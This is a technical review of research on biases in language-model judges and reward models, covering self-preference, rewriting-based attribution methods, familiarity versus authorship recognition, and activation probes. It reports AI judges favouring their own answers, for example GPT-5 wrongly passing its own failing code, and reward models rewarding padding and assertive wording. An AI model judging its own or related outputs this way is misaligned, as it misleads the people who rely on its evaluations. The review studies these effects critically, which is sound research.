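| Explainer after training on test results | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Even the best explainer failed in at least one direction more than half the time. GPT-4o's explanations failed nearly two-thirds of the time, and they are typical of what a user gets by asking a capable model why one text scored higher.

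The first row understates how well the older method works. Jiang and colleagues test all 15 attributes and report which edits matter, but here GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair in advance. The 21% therefore measures how well GPT-4o guessed which attributes mattered.

An explanation can fail because the feature doesn't affect the reward model's score, because the rewriter didn't change the feature properly, or because the feature was present in both responses or in neither. The published rates fit a total of about 900 explanations, three for every pair, so explanations that failed the check in step 2 apparently count as failures. This would explain how the first row can be below 25%, the rate at which explanations would pass both tests if the two scores moved at random.

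In another measurement, He and colleagues gave a model one explanation and both responses, and asked which response should score higher based on the explanation alone. For FsfairX, the trained explainer's proposals pointed to the higher-scored response 91.6% of the time, but only 48.4% passed the rewriting test. Many of the proposed features were therefore present in the preferred text but had no demonstrated effect on its score.

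The test is also easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts. In one example, two responses to the question "Why are waves always on land?" scored 4.63 and −4.16. The proposed feature was an invitation to specify the type of wave. Removing the invitation lowered the higher score by 0.31, so the explanation passed, although it accounted for less than 4% of the 8.78 gap between the responses.

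Some edits improve a text in ways other than adding the suspected feature. One response to a question about why cattle can fly gave a muddled account that mentioned cattle having "wings or the ability to fly". The proposed feature was answering the question directly before giving context. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose by 2.73. But this edit also supplied a clear, correct answer, which probably contributed to the increase. Removing the feature from the other response mostly moved the answer to a later sentence, and lowered the score by only 1.31.

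He and colleagues checked the quality of the rewrites on a sample of 50 pairs. GPT-5-mini, which had written the rewrites, gave them average scores of 9.6 out of 10 for adding a feature and 9.3 for removing one. GPT-4.1-mini, from the same developer, gave 9.5 and 9.2. Scores from people or from an unrelated model would be more convincing, since a model's bias towards its own text is the kind of problem these methods are meant to study.

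The explanations have some practical value. He and colleagues collected features that raised scores without improving quality, such as padding and more assertive wording. They added these features to rejected responses and retrained the reward models on the altered responses. RM-Mistral's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so the features account for about 2.5 points of the gain. They account for 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for Skywork.

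### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one feature of a text may also fix spelling, smooth the phrasing or drop a detail, so comparing the original with the rewrite captures the effects of all these changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by asking the model to restore the feature in a second rewrite and then comparing the two rewrites.

Suppose researchers want to know how much a reward model values bulleted lists.

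| Version of the text | Has lists | Other wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Original | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | No | Rewriter's | 1.4 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | Rewriter's | 1.7 |

The two estimates are

single-rewrite effect = R(original) − R(first rewrite) = 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6

double-rewrite effect = R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite) = 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3

where R is the reward model's score. The original and the second rewrite both have lists, so the difference of 0.3 between them comes from the rewriter's other changes. The single-rewrite effect includes that 0.3. In the double-rewrite effect, the other changes fall on both sides and cancel.

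For a text that starts without lists, the rewriter adds them first and then removes them. Reber and colleagues average the effect over many texts, separately for those that started with the feature and those that started without it. The two averages can differ, since removing lists from a text that needs them may have a larger effect than adding them to one that doesn't. The method extends to a judge if the preference score against a fixed rival text replaces R.

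To test the estimator, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews starting with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Restoring the initial vowel left the score at −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite method would give an effect of −2 points for starting with a vowel, and the double-rewrite method an effect of zero. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate averaged over the dataset moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite average stayed near zero.

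For real reward models too, simply comparing long responses with short ones suggested a much stronger preference for length than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But their estimate describes the kind of lengthening that GPT-4o does, and other kinds of padding could have a different effect.

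The estimator is correct on average if the rewriter's other changes are equally likely whichever way it changes the feature, and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. Either assumption can fail. If the rewriter tends to include an extra detail whenever it adds lists, and that detail raises the score by 0.1, then only 0.2 of the double-rewrite effect in the example comes from the lists.

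RewardExplainer uses a single rewrite in each of its two tests. Requiring a feature to pass both gives some protection against a rewriter that improves every text, because adding a feature would then raise scores too easily, but removing one would often fail to lower them. It doesn't protect against changes that accompany the feature itself, such as the correct answer in the cattle example. A second rewrite would not reliably remove these changes either, because they depend on whether the edit adds or removes the feature.

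### Restyling both answers

Rewriting can test whether self-preference depends on style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of both models in a pair into the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, then measured the bias again. The table gives each judge's bias as a DBG score, in percentage points.

| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
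| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four scores fell, which suggests that style contributes to the bias. The changes for the two larger models are too small to mean much, because a fall of 0.8 points on 500 questions is a difference of four comparisons.

The large fall for Llama-3.1-8B has another possible explanation. Its opponent was Llama-3.1-70B, a much better model, and DeepSeek-V3 may have repaired some of the smaller model's answers when it rewrote them. Even a judge that picks at random gets a lower DBG score when its own answers improve. If its answers deserved to win 31% of comparisons before the rewriting and 43% afterwards, its score would fall from 19 to 7 without any change in how it judges.

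Chen and colleagues checked whether the content had stayed the same by plotting embeddings of the answers before and after rewriting. The two sets of points largely overlapped, which shows that the answers kept their general subject matter. But correcting a mistake would barely move an embedding, so the plot could miss such changes. The plotted answers also came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose answers probably needed less correction than the 8B model's.

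In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two base models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on the same conversations. The models' bias scores were 2.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained separately. Shared training data should make the models write more alike, but it also changes how they judge, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style.

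### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made a much smaller edit. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each answer gave an option and a short reason for choosing it. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

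Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges more likely to reject their own wrong answers. Judges also became slightly worse at identifying which answer they had written. Mahbub and Feng report these figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | Accuracy at recognising its own answer |
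|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had each judge compare answers by two other models, with and without the same edits. Judges changed their preferences much more when the edited answer was their own. Thirty people also made 2,500 blind comparisons of original and edited answers and showed no detectable preference. These checks make it unlikely that a general loss of quality explains the result.

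It is less clear that the edit worked by preventing recognition. Mistral-Small improved most, yet it had hardly ever recognised its own answers before the edit, and its recognition fell by only about one point. In a second experiment, on code, another model rewrote the judge's incorrect programs in a different style, and the researchers checked that the output stayed the same. When the rewritten programs were compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct ones, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, but its self-recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 22 problems, so they are weak evidence against the recognition explanation. The synonyms could also have made the answer less familiar to the judge without affecting whether it recognised the author.

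Researchers also need to compare the effect with ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original comparisons, replacing each judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong ones. Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points more than the substitutes, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave theirs 6.5 and 7.6 points less, so those two judges had no excess self-preference for the synonyms to remove.

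When Mahbub and Feng also applied the edit to the judges' correct answers, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. That judge had overestimated its own win rate, at 73% instead of 66%. Making it less favourable to its own answers evidently also turned some of its correct verdicts into wrong ones.

### Why the bias came back

Mahbub and Feng tested whether removing the difference in style altogether would reduce self-preference more than a small change of style does. They had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges then chose their own wrong answers more often, and also became more likely to identify those answers as their own.

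Mahbub and Feng attribute the reversal to *shared belief*. Even when the two answers have the same style, the judge can tell which one gives the option it agrees with, and it chooses that one. This must be part of the explanation, since a model that thinks B is correct has good reason to prefer an answer of B. It also helps to explain the rise in self-recognition. When the judge has worded both answers, its best remaining way to identify the one that was originally its own is to look for the option it would have chosen.

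However, shared belief more easily explains why a preference persists after paraphrasing than why it grows. Suppose a judge's preference score for its own wrong answer is 0.90, with 0.30 coming from style and 0.60 from agreement with the option that answer chose. Paraphrasing the other answer to match the style should reduce the score to 0.60. The score would rise above 0.90 only if the judge gave the option more weight once the styles matched, or if the paraphrase changed something else.

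A simpler explanation may be that editing tends to make an answer slightly less convincing. The synonyms went into the judge's own answer, while the paraphrase replaced the competitor's, so the first edit would lower self-preference and the second would raise it. The quality checks are evidence against this for the synonyms, but they did not cover the paraphrases, which change far more than two words. The paraphraser was also the judge that had got the question wrong, and it may have weakened the argument for a correct answer that contradicted its own, without being instructed to.

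Comparing how judges that wrote neither answer rate the same pairs before and after the paraphrase could settle much of this. If their preferences also shifted towards the wrong answer, the paraphrase must have damaged the correct one. A shift in the author's preference alone would rule out the quality explanation.

Mahbub and Feng instead tested shared belief by pairing the judge's wrong option with reasoning by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with reasoning by the judge. The three stronger judges became more inclined to choose the competitor's option when they had written the argument for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that these judges favour their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice. But a strong model arguing for the correct option will usually produce a better argument than a weaker model defending a wrong one. An uninvolved judge might well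 make the same choice, so this test needs the same control.

### The rewriter's own style

Any language model used for rewriting adds its own habits to the text. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that paraphrasing by language models changes style much more than content, and moves the style towards the paraphraser's own. Classifiers trained to identify authors then often attributed the text to the paraphraser.

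The effect can be strong enough to hide most of a text's original style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used measurements of style to match rewritten personal narratives to the closest of 300 source texts. The closest match was the true source for 14.3% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 1.7% by Claude Sonnet and 1.0% by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.3% expected from random guessing.

But rewriting doesn't necessarily hide which model wrote the original. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers trained on paraphrased responses identified the source model about as accurately as classifiers trained on the originals, though summarising the responses made identification harder. These findings are compatible, because telling a few models apart is much easier than finding one text among 300, and a trained classifier can use content habits, such as which points a model includes.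 *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites evidence of signals that distinguish even models differing only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. If judges can use the traces that classifiers find, the bias that remained after Chen and colleagues restyled both answers could still depend partly on authorship.

For most questions about preferences, a second rewrite can cancel the effect of the rewriter's style. In research on self-preference, however, that style can change what is being studied. If the judge rewrites the other model's text, it ends up comparing two texts in its own words. If an uninvolved rewriter changes the length of the judge's text, it may also remove the wording the judge favours. Changing only the stated author avoids both problems, but cannot test a feature of the text.

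The pair of summaries with a preference score of 0.90 shows how this can mislead. Suppose 0.50 of the score comes from the brevity of the judge's own summary and 0.40 from its wording. An uninvolved model lengthens that summary and then shortens it again, leaving the other summary unchanged.

| Version of the judge's summary | Effect of brevity | Effect of wording | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
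| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Lengthened by the uninvolved model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortened again by the same model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Comparing the original with a single rewrite would attribute the whole 0.90 difference to brevity. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.50. RATE treats the remaining 0.40, the difference between the original and the second rewrite, as rewriting error, but here it estimates how much the judge favours its own wording. If the judge did the rewriting, its wording would remain in every version and the scores would be 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90. The estimated effect of brevity would still be correct, but the scores would not show the judge's preference for its own wording.

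With real summaries, the 0.40 would also include any change in quality from rewriting and any preference the judge has for the rewriter's style. Judges that wrote neither summary can score the same versions to estimate the change in quality. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated rewriters would show whether the result depends on one model's style.

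## Whether judges favour familiar wording or recognised authorship

A judge model may favour its own text for at least two reasons. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually easy to predict. According to the *recognition hypothesis*, judges identify some text as their own and favour it for that reason.

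An ordinary comparison can't separate familiar wording from recognised authorship, because a language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. Panickssery and colleagues even generated their summaries with a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which a judge's own text is improbable to it or another writer's text is probable.

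| Case | Familiarity predicts | Recognition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's text is just as predictable to the judge | No preference | The judge prefers its own text |
| The judge fails to identify its own text | The judge still prefers it | No preference |
| A label gives the wrong author | No change | The preference follows the label |

A judge may favour a text partly because its wording is familiar and partly because the judge recognises who wrote it. These explanations may also overlap, since a judge could use predictability as a clue to authorship. Researchers have examined this possibility by studying models' activations.

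### Calculating perplexity

Researchers usually measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it.

Suppose a judge gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their logarithms are −0.22, −0.69, −2.30 and −0.92, with a mean of −1.03, so the perplexity is exp(1.03), or 2.8. On average, the judge is as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 2.8 equally likely options. The third token contributes more than half of the sum of the logarithms. Replacing it with a more expected word that has a probability of 0.5 would lower the perplexity to 1.9.

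Perplexity also depends on what comes before the text. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured it for short answers to exam questions in *Fairness or Fluency?*. A correct answer could get a high perplexity because the model would have phrased its reply differently. They therefore had each model answer the question freely, used GPT-4.1 to fit the exam answer into that style of reply, and counted only the tokens that carried the answer. Studies that skip such steps may partly measure how well a text fits the prompt.

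### Predictable text by any author

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed the familiarity hypothesis and tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two chatbots. They first measured how strongly eight judges favoured their own answers. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, which gives a bias of 0.52.

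Some of that difference probably comes from errors in the human verdicts. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons, and it lost the other 278. If 5% of the human verdicts were wrong at random, about 37% of those losses should have been wins, and GPT-4 would have been right to choose its own answer in those cases.

Wataoka and colleagues then studied six open models whose perplexities they could calculate. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often each judge and people chose the first answer in each group. Most judges leaned towards the more predictable answer. Four of them (two versions of Vicuna, Koala-13B and a model from the OpenAssistant project) did so clearly more strongly than people. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

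The most useful comparison is between pairs that include the judge's own answer and pairs written entirely by other models. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. This fits the familiarity prediction in the first row of the table, and Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models prefer their own text because it is familiar to them.

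That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The six judges were small, early chatbots that may have been unable to recognise their own writing. If so, recognition could not have affected their choices, and the result is weak evidence about judges that can recognise theirs. The study also left GPT-4, the judge with the most bias, out of this analysis because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The OpenAssistant model fits the hypothesis poorly too, because it favoured predictable text more than people did but its measured self-preference was slightly negative.

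### Families of models

*Who Judges Matters* applied the familiarity hypothesis to model families. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge assessed its own answers, so the study measures a preference for other models in the judge's family, and correct recognition of its own answers can't explain the results. A judge could still mistake an answer from one of those models for its own.

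To measure how much a judge favours its own model family, the study compared the support that the family's answers received from that judge with the support the same answers received from the other three judges. Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and the average over the four families was 6.7. This comparison corrects for differences in answer quality. A simpler measure is how much more often a judge chooses its own family's answers than other families' answers. It gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi none, but these scores mostly reflected how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95.

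Answers from a judge's own model family were also much more predictable to the judge. Their mean log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

The study then used logistic regression to test whether this difference could explain the family preference, controlling for the quality of each family, length and similarity of style. Being from the judge's family added 0.299 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. When the regression also included the judge's log-probabilities for the two answers, the family coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

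### Why the 61% is not a causal share

*Who Judges Matters* warns against concluding from this result that familiarity causes 61% of the family preference, and a small example shows why.

A hypothetical judge bases its preferences only on clarity. A clear answer gains 0.50 in log-odds, and neither predictability nor family has any effect. In the judge's own family, 80% of answers are clear, compared with 20% in other families. In every family, 90% of clear answers and 10% of unclear ones are predictable to the judge.

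| Answers compared | Clear, own family | Clear, other families | Average advantage of own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Predictable only | 97% | 69% | 0.14 |
| Unpredictable only | 31% | 3% | 0.14 |

Controlling for predictability cuts the family advantage from 0.30 to 0.14, even though predictability does not influence this judge. The advantage falls because predictable answers are mostly clear, so controlling for predictability also controls for much of the difference in clarity.

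The study's controls for quality don't rule this out. Its main quality measure is a single score for each family, which can't capture differences between individual answers. The researchers also added human verdicts for 248 pairs on which two annotators had agreed, and the family coefficient hardly changed, from 0.370 to 0.382. This is good evidence that the family preference isn't just a response to qualities people notice. However, the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they saw, and judges may value qualities that people overlook.

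Adding a variable to a logistic regression can also change the family coefficient for a purely mathematical reason, even if the judge behaves the same way. Suppose half of all answers have log-odds of winning of −2 and half have +2, because of something unrelated to family, and coming from the judge's family adds exactly 1 in both halves. The chance of winning rises from 12% to 27% in the first half and from 88% to 95% in the second. Averaged over both halves, it rises from 50% to 61%, which corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.45. If the regression includes the variable that separates the halves, the coefficient becomes 1.

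Adding a useful predictor to a logistic regression tends to raise the other coefficients, but here the family coefficient fell. The effect was also probably tiny, since a one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood advantage added only 0.144 to the log-odds. An unmeasured common cause, such as clarity in the example, is a much more serious concern.

The remaining 39% is also hard to interpret, because the study calculated log-probabilities from only the first 400 characters of each answer. If the rest of the answer was also familiar to the judge, some of the familiarity effect would remain in the family coefficient. A stronger test, which the study recommends, would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same.

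### Preferences that remain at equal perplexity

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared texts with similar perplexities. Its judges assessed one output at a time and decided whether it met a specific criterion. Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench tests whether their code works. The third, HealthBench, covers medical conversations, and its gold labels came from a majority vote of five models.

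The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed an output that failed a criterion. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Nine judges had published weights, so the researchers could sort the outputs into quarters by perplexity.

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 within each quarter. In the most predictable quarter, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Self-preference therefore remained on two of the three benchmarks, though only barely on HealthBench. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

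This is weaker evidence against familiarity than it appears, because a quarter of all outputs covers a wide range of perplexities, and a judge's own outputs could still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. Matching each output with another of almost the same perplexity would be a better test.

The result for code may also come from the shared belief that Mahbub and Feng proposed. A judge that still misunderstands a problem may accept its own faulty code, even if it neither finds the wording familiar nor recognises the code as its own. GPT-5, which was not among the nine judges, wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code. The gap remained large when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's code with that of one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. This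 comparison doesn't rule out shared belief, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

Judges also have preferences about wording that perplexity doesn't capture. Zhou and colleagues had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most models favoured English when the question was in English. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages, the correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. Adding the language of the answers to the regression explained more, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The researchers acknowledge that errors in measuring perplexity may partly explain the weak correlation.

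Reward models also respond to style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that they systematically reward or penalise answers for resembling the writing of particular language models. A reward model writes no answers, so a preference for a style can evidently develop without the judge recognising its own text. A simple correction that worked for length bias did not remove the style preference, which suggests that the preference involves more than one easily isolated property.

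### Training a judge to recognise its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues tested the recognition hypothesis by changing how well models recognise their own summaries. They trained GPT-3.5 to identify which of two news summaries it had written. If recognition causes self-preference, a judge that gets better at recognising its own summaries should also favour them more.

Any training might change a judge's preferences, so the researchers also trained versions of the model on unrelated tasks. The tasks included choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and answering at random. The table shows results for versions trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail articles. Each score is the average probability the model assigned to its own summary, first when asked which summary it had written and then when asked which it preferred.

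| Training of GPT-3.5 | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognising its own summary (500 articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Choosing the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Choosing the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Answering at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recognition and preference moved together in every version of the model. Training it to recognise its own CNN/DailyMail summaries also raised its self-preference on new data, from 0.58 to 0.79 on XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, though they say their experiments can't fully establish it.

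The control tasks suggest another explanation. Training a model to choose the longer summary made it claim another model's or a person's summary as its own about 83% of the time. It had probably learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question was, since the prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical and end by asking for "1" or "2". A model that gives the same answer when asked which summary it wrote and which it prefers will have equal scores for recognition and preference, whatever rule it follows.

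Training a model to recognise its own summaries may teach it to pick them in response to any question about two summaries, in which case its preference for them would rise without recognition being the reason. The results for individual pairs fit this only partly. After recognition training on CNN/DailyMail, the rank correlation between the model's confidence in the two answers was 0.42, hardly higher than the 0.37 before training. This could mean that the model still treated the questions differently, or that almost all its probabilities were so close to 1 that their ranking was mostly noise. Asking the trained model an unrelated question, such as which summary mentions more people, would help to show whether it picks its own summary regardless of the question.

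Panickssery and colleagues also trained Llama 2, but some of the published scores contradict each other. A version trained always to answer "1" had an average recognition score of 0.95 on CNN/DailyMail, yet about 98% of its verdicts reversed when the summaries were swapped. When a verdict reverses, the judge has assigned its own summary a probability below 0.5 in one of the two orders, so that pair's average can't exceed 0.75.

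### Claiming the best answer

A judge that seems to recognise its own text may only be choosing the text it rates best. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with a method based on security questions. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it identify itself, such as a request to invent an entity with three unusual powers. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each was then asked to pick out its own answer from two, three or five options. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, and varied the order of the options.

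Davidson and colleagues found no general or consistent ability in language models to recognise their own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. Weaker models tended to claim the answers of stronger ones, and the models' rankings of each other's answers resembled public rankings of ability. When asked which answer they preferred, the models chose in much the same way.

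Text quality could explain the link between recognition and preference before any training. If a model answers "Which did you write?" by choosing the better text, its recognition and preference scores will correlate even if recognition does not cause the preference. A strong model will also seem to recognise itself, because its own answers are usually among the best. In the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 scored highest on both.

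Davidson and colleagues found some questions on which models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because the answers had a distinctive introduction, refusal or format. Models therefore seem able to recognise their own answers when the clues are obvious. All ten models tested are now old, so the results don't show what current judges can do.

The same problem affects a second analysis by Pombal and colleagues. They asked each of the nine judges whether it had written each output, then calculated self-preference separately for the judge's own outputs that it recognised and those it did not.

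| Benchmark | Self-preference ratio, recognised | Self-preference ratio, not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The ratio was higher for recognised outputs on all three benchmarks, though the difference on IFEval was within the margin of error. The result for code appears to strongly support the recognition hypothesis, since the judges showed no self-preference for code they did not recognise.

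But judges may have claimed programs as their own when the code looked correct to them, and denied writing the ones with visible mistakes. They would then wrongly pass more of the programs they had claimed, which would produce the same table. Judges that wrote none of the programs could serve as a control, as with Mahbub and Feng's paraphrases. If these judges also wrongly passed more of the claimed programs, those programs were probably just more convincing.

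### Changing the stated author

Researchers can use labels to change what a judge is told about authorship without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues added the name of the source after each summary, then swapped the names. The table gives the average probability that each judge assigned to the summary it had really written.

| Judge and dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
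|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSum | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

On XSum, swapping the labels reversed both judges' preferences, so that they favoured the summary labelled as their own. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 still strongly preferred its own summary even when it was labelled as someone else's, so most of its preference there must have come from the text. Swapping the labels hardly changed Llama 2's scores on either dataset.

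The labels named particular models, so a judge might also have responded to a model's reputation. The 2026 study *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoided this by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". It tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The study also removed differences in writing style by having each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The judges then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. No model had written any of the sentences, but each model's selections were distinctive. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

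Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. The average difference fell to 0.003 points once the analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that rated nearly everything the same. The selections therefore contained information about which model had made them, but the judges as a group did not favour their own.

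The researchers interpret this as evidence against familiarity, because a judge should find its own kind of selection familiar. But the hypothesis of Wataoka and colleagues is about how predictable the wording is, and all the wording came from the same list, so a judge that favours predictable wording would have had little reason to favour its own selections. The result fits the recognition hypothesis equally well if the judges couldn't tell which selections were theirs.

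For the labelled test, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with one from another model that the judge had rated similarly. They then showed each selection with both labels.

| Who made the selection | Rating when labelled the judge's own | Rating when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Another model | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The label changed the average rating by 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. The label's effect was largest for "dimensionality", or how much the story elements depend on one another. On that scale, the judges' own selections scored 5.2 with the correct label and 4.6 with the wrong one.

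All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, six judges raised their ratings under the "own" label and lowered them under the other-model label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under the other-model label.

The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals that a model not among the judges had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall rating by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and its novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility rating by 0.12. Simple favouritism would have raised all three, so the labels may partly work by suggesting what kind of proposal to expect.

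These experiments show that judges respond to what they are told about authorship. The recognition hypothesis also requires judges to detect authorship in unlabelled text, which the experiments don't show. How much the response to labels could contribute to ordinary self-preference depends on how well the judge can identify its own work.

Suppose that a judge adds 0.43 points to a text labelled as its own, and adds the same amount when it guesses that an unlabelled text is its own. If its guesses are right 60% of the time, it will add the points to 60% of its own texts and 40% of the others. This gives its own texts an average advantage of 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.09 points. With 75% accuracy, the advantage would be about 0.22 points. A judge that guesses at chance would give its own texts no average advantage, however strongly it responds to labels.

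## Probing for authorship in a model's activations

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten language models a text and asked which of the ten had written it. The models were right just over 10% of the time, no better than guessing. On texts of about 500 words, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. However, a model's activations may contain information about authorship that its answers don't reveal.

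### Training a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain some information. To build one for authorship, they run the model on its own texts and on texts by others, and record the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b to the formula

P(own text) = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. The language model itself stays unchanged.

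Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. A text with activations (1, 0.5) would score 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the model wrote it. A text with activations (−0.5, 1) would score −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18.

Real vectors are far longer. Llama-3-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe trained on fewer texts than that can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so researchers have to measure its accuracy on texts left out of its training.

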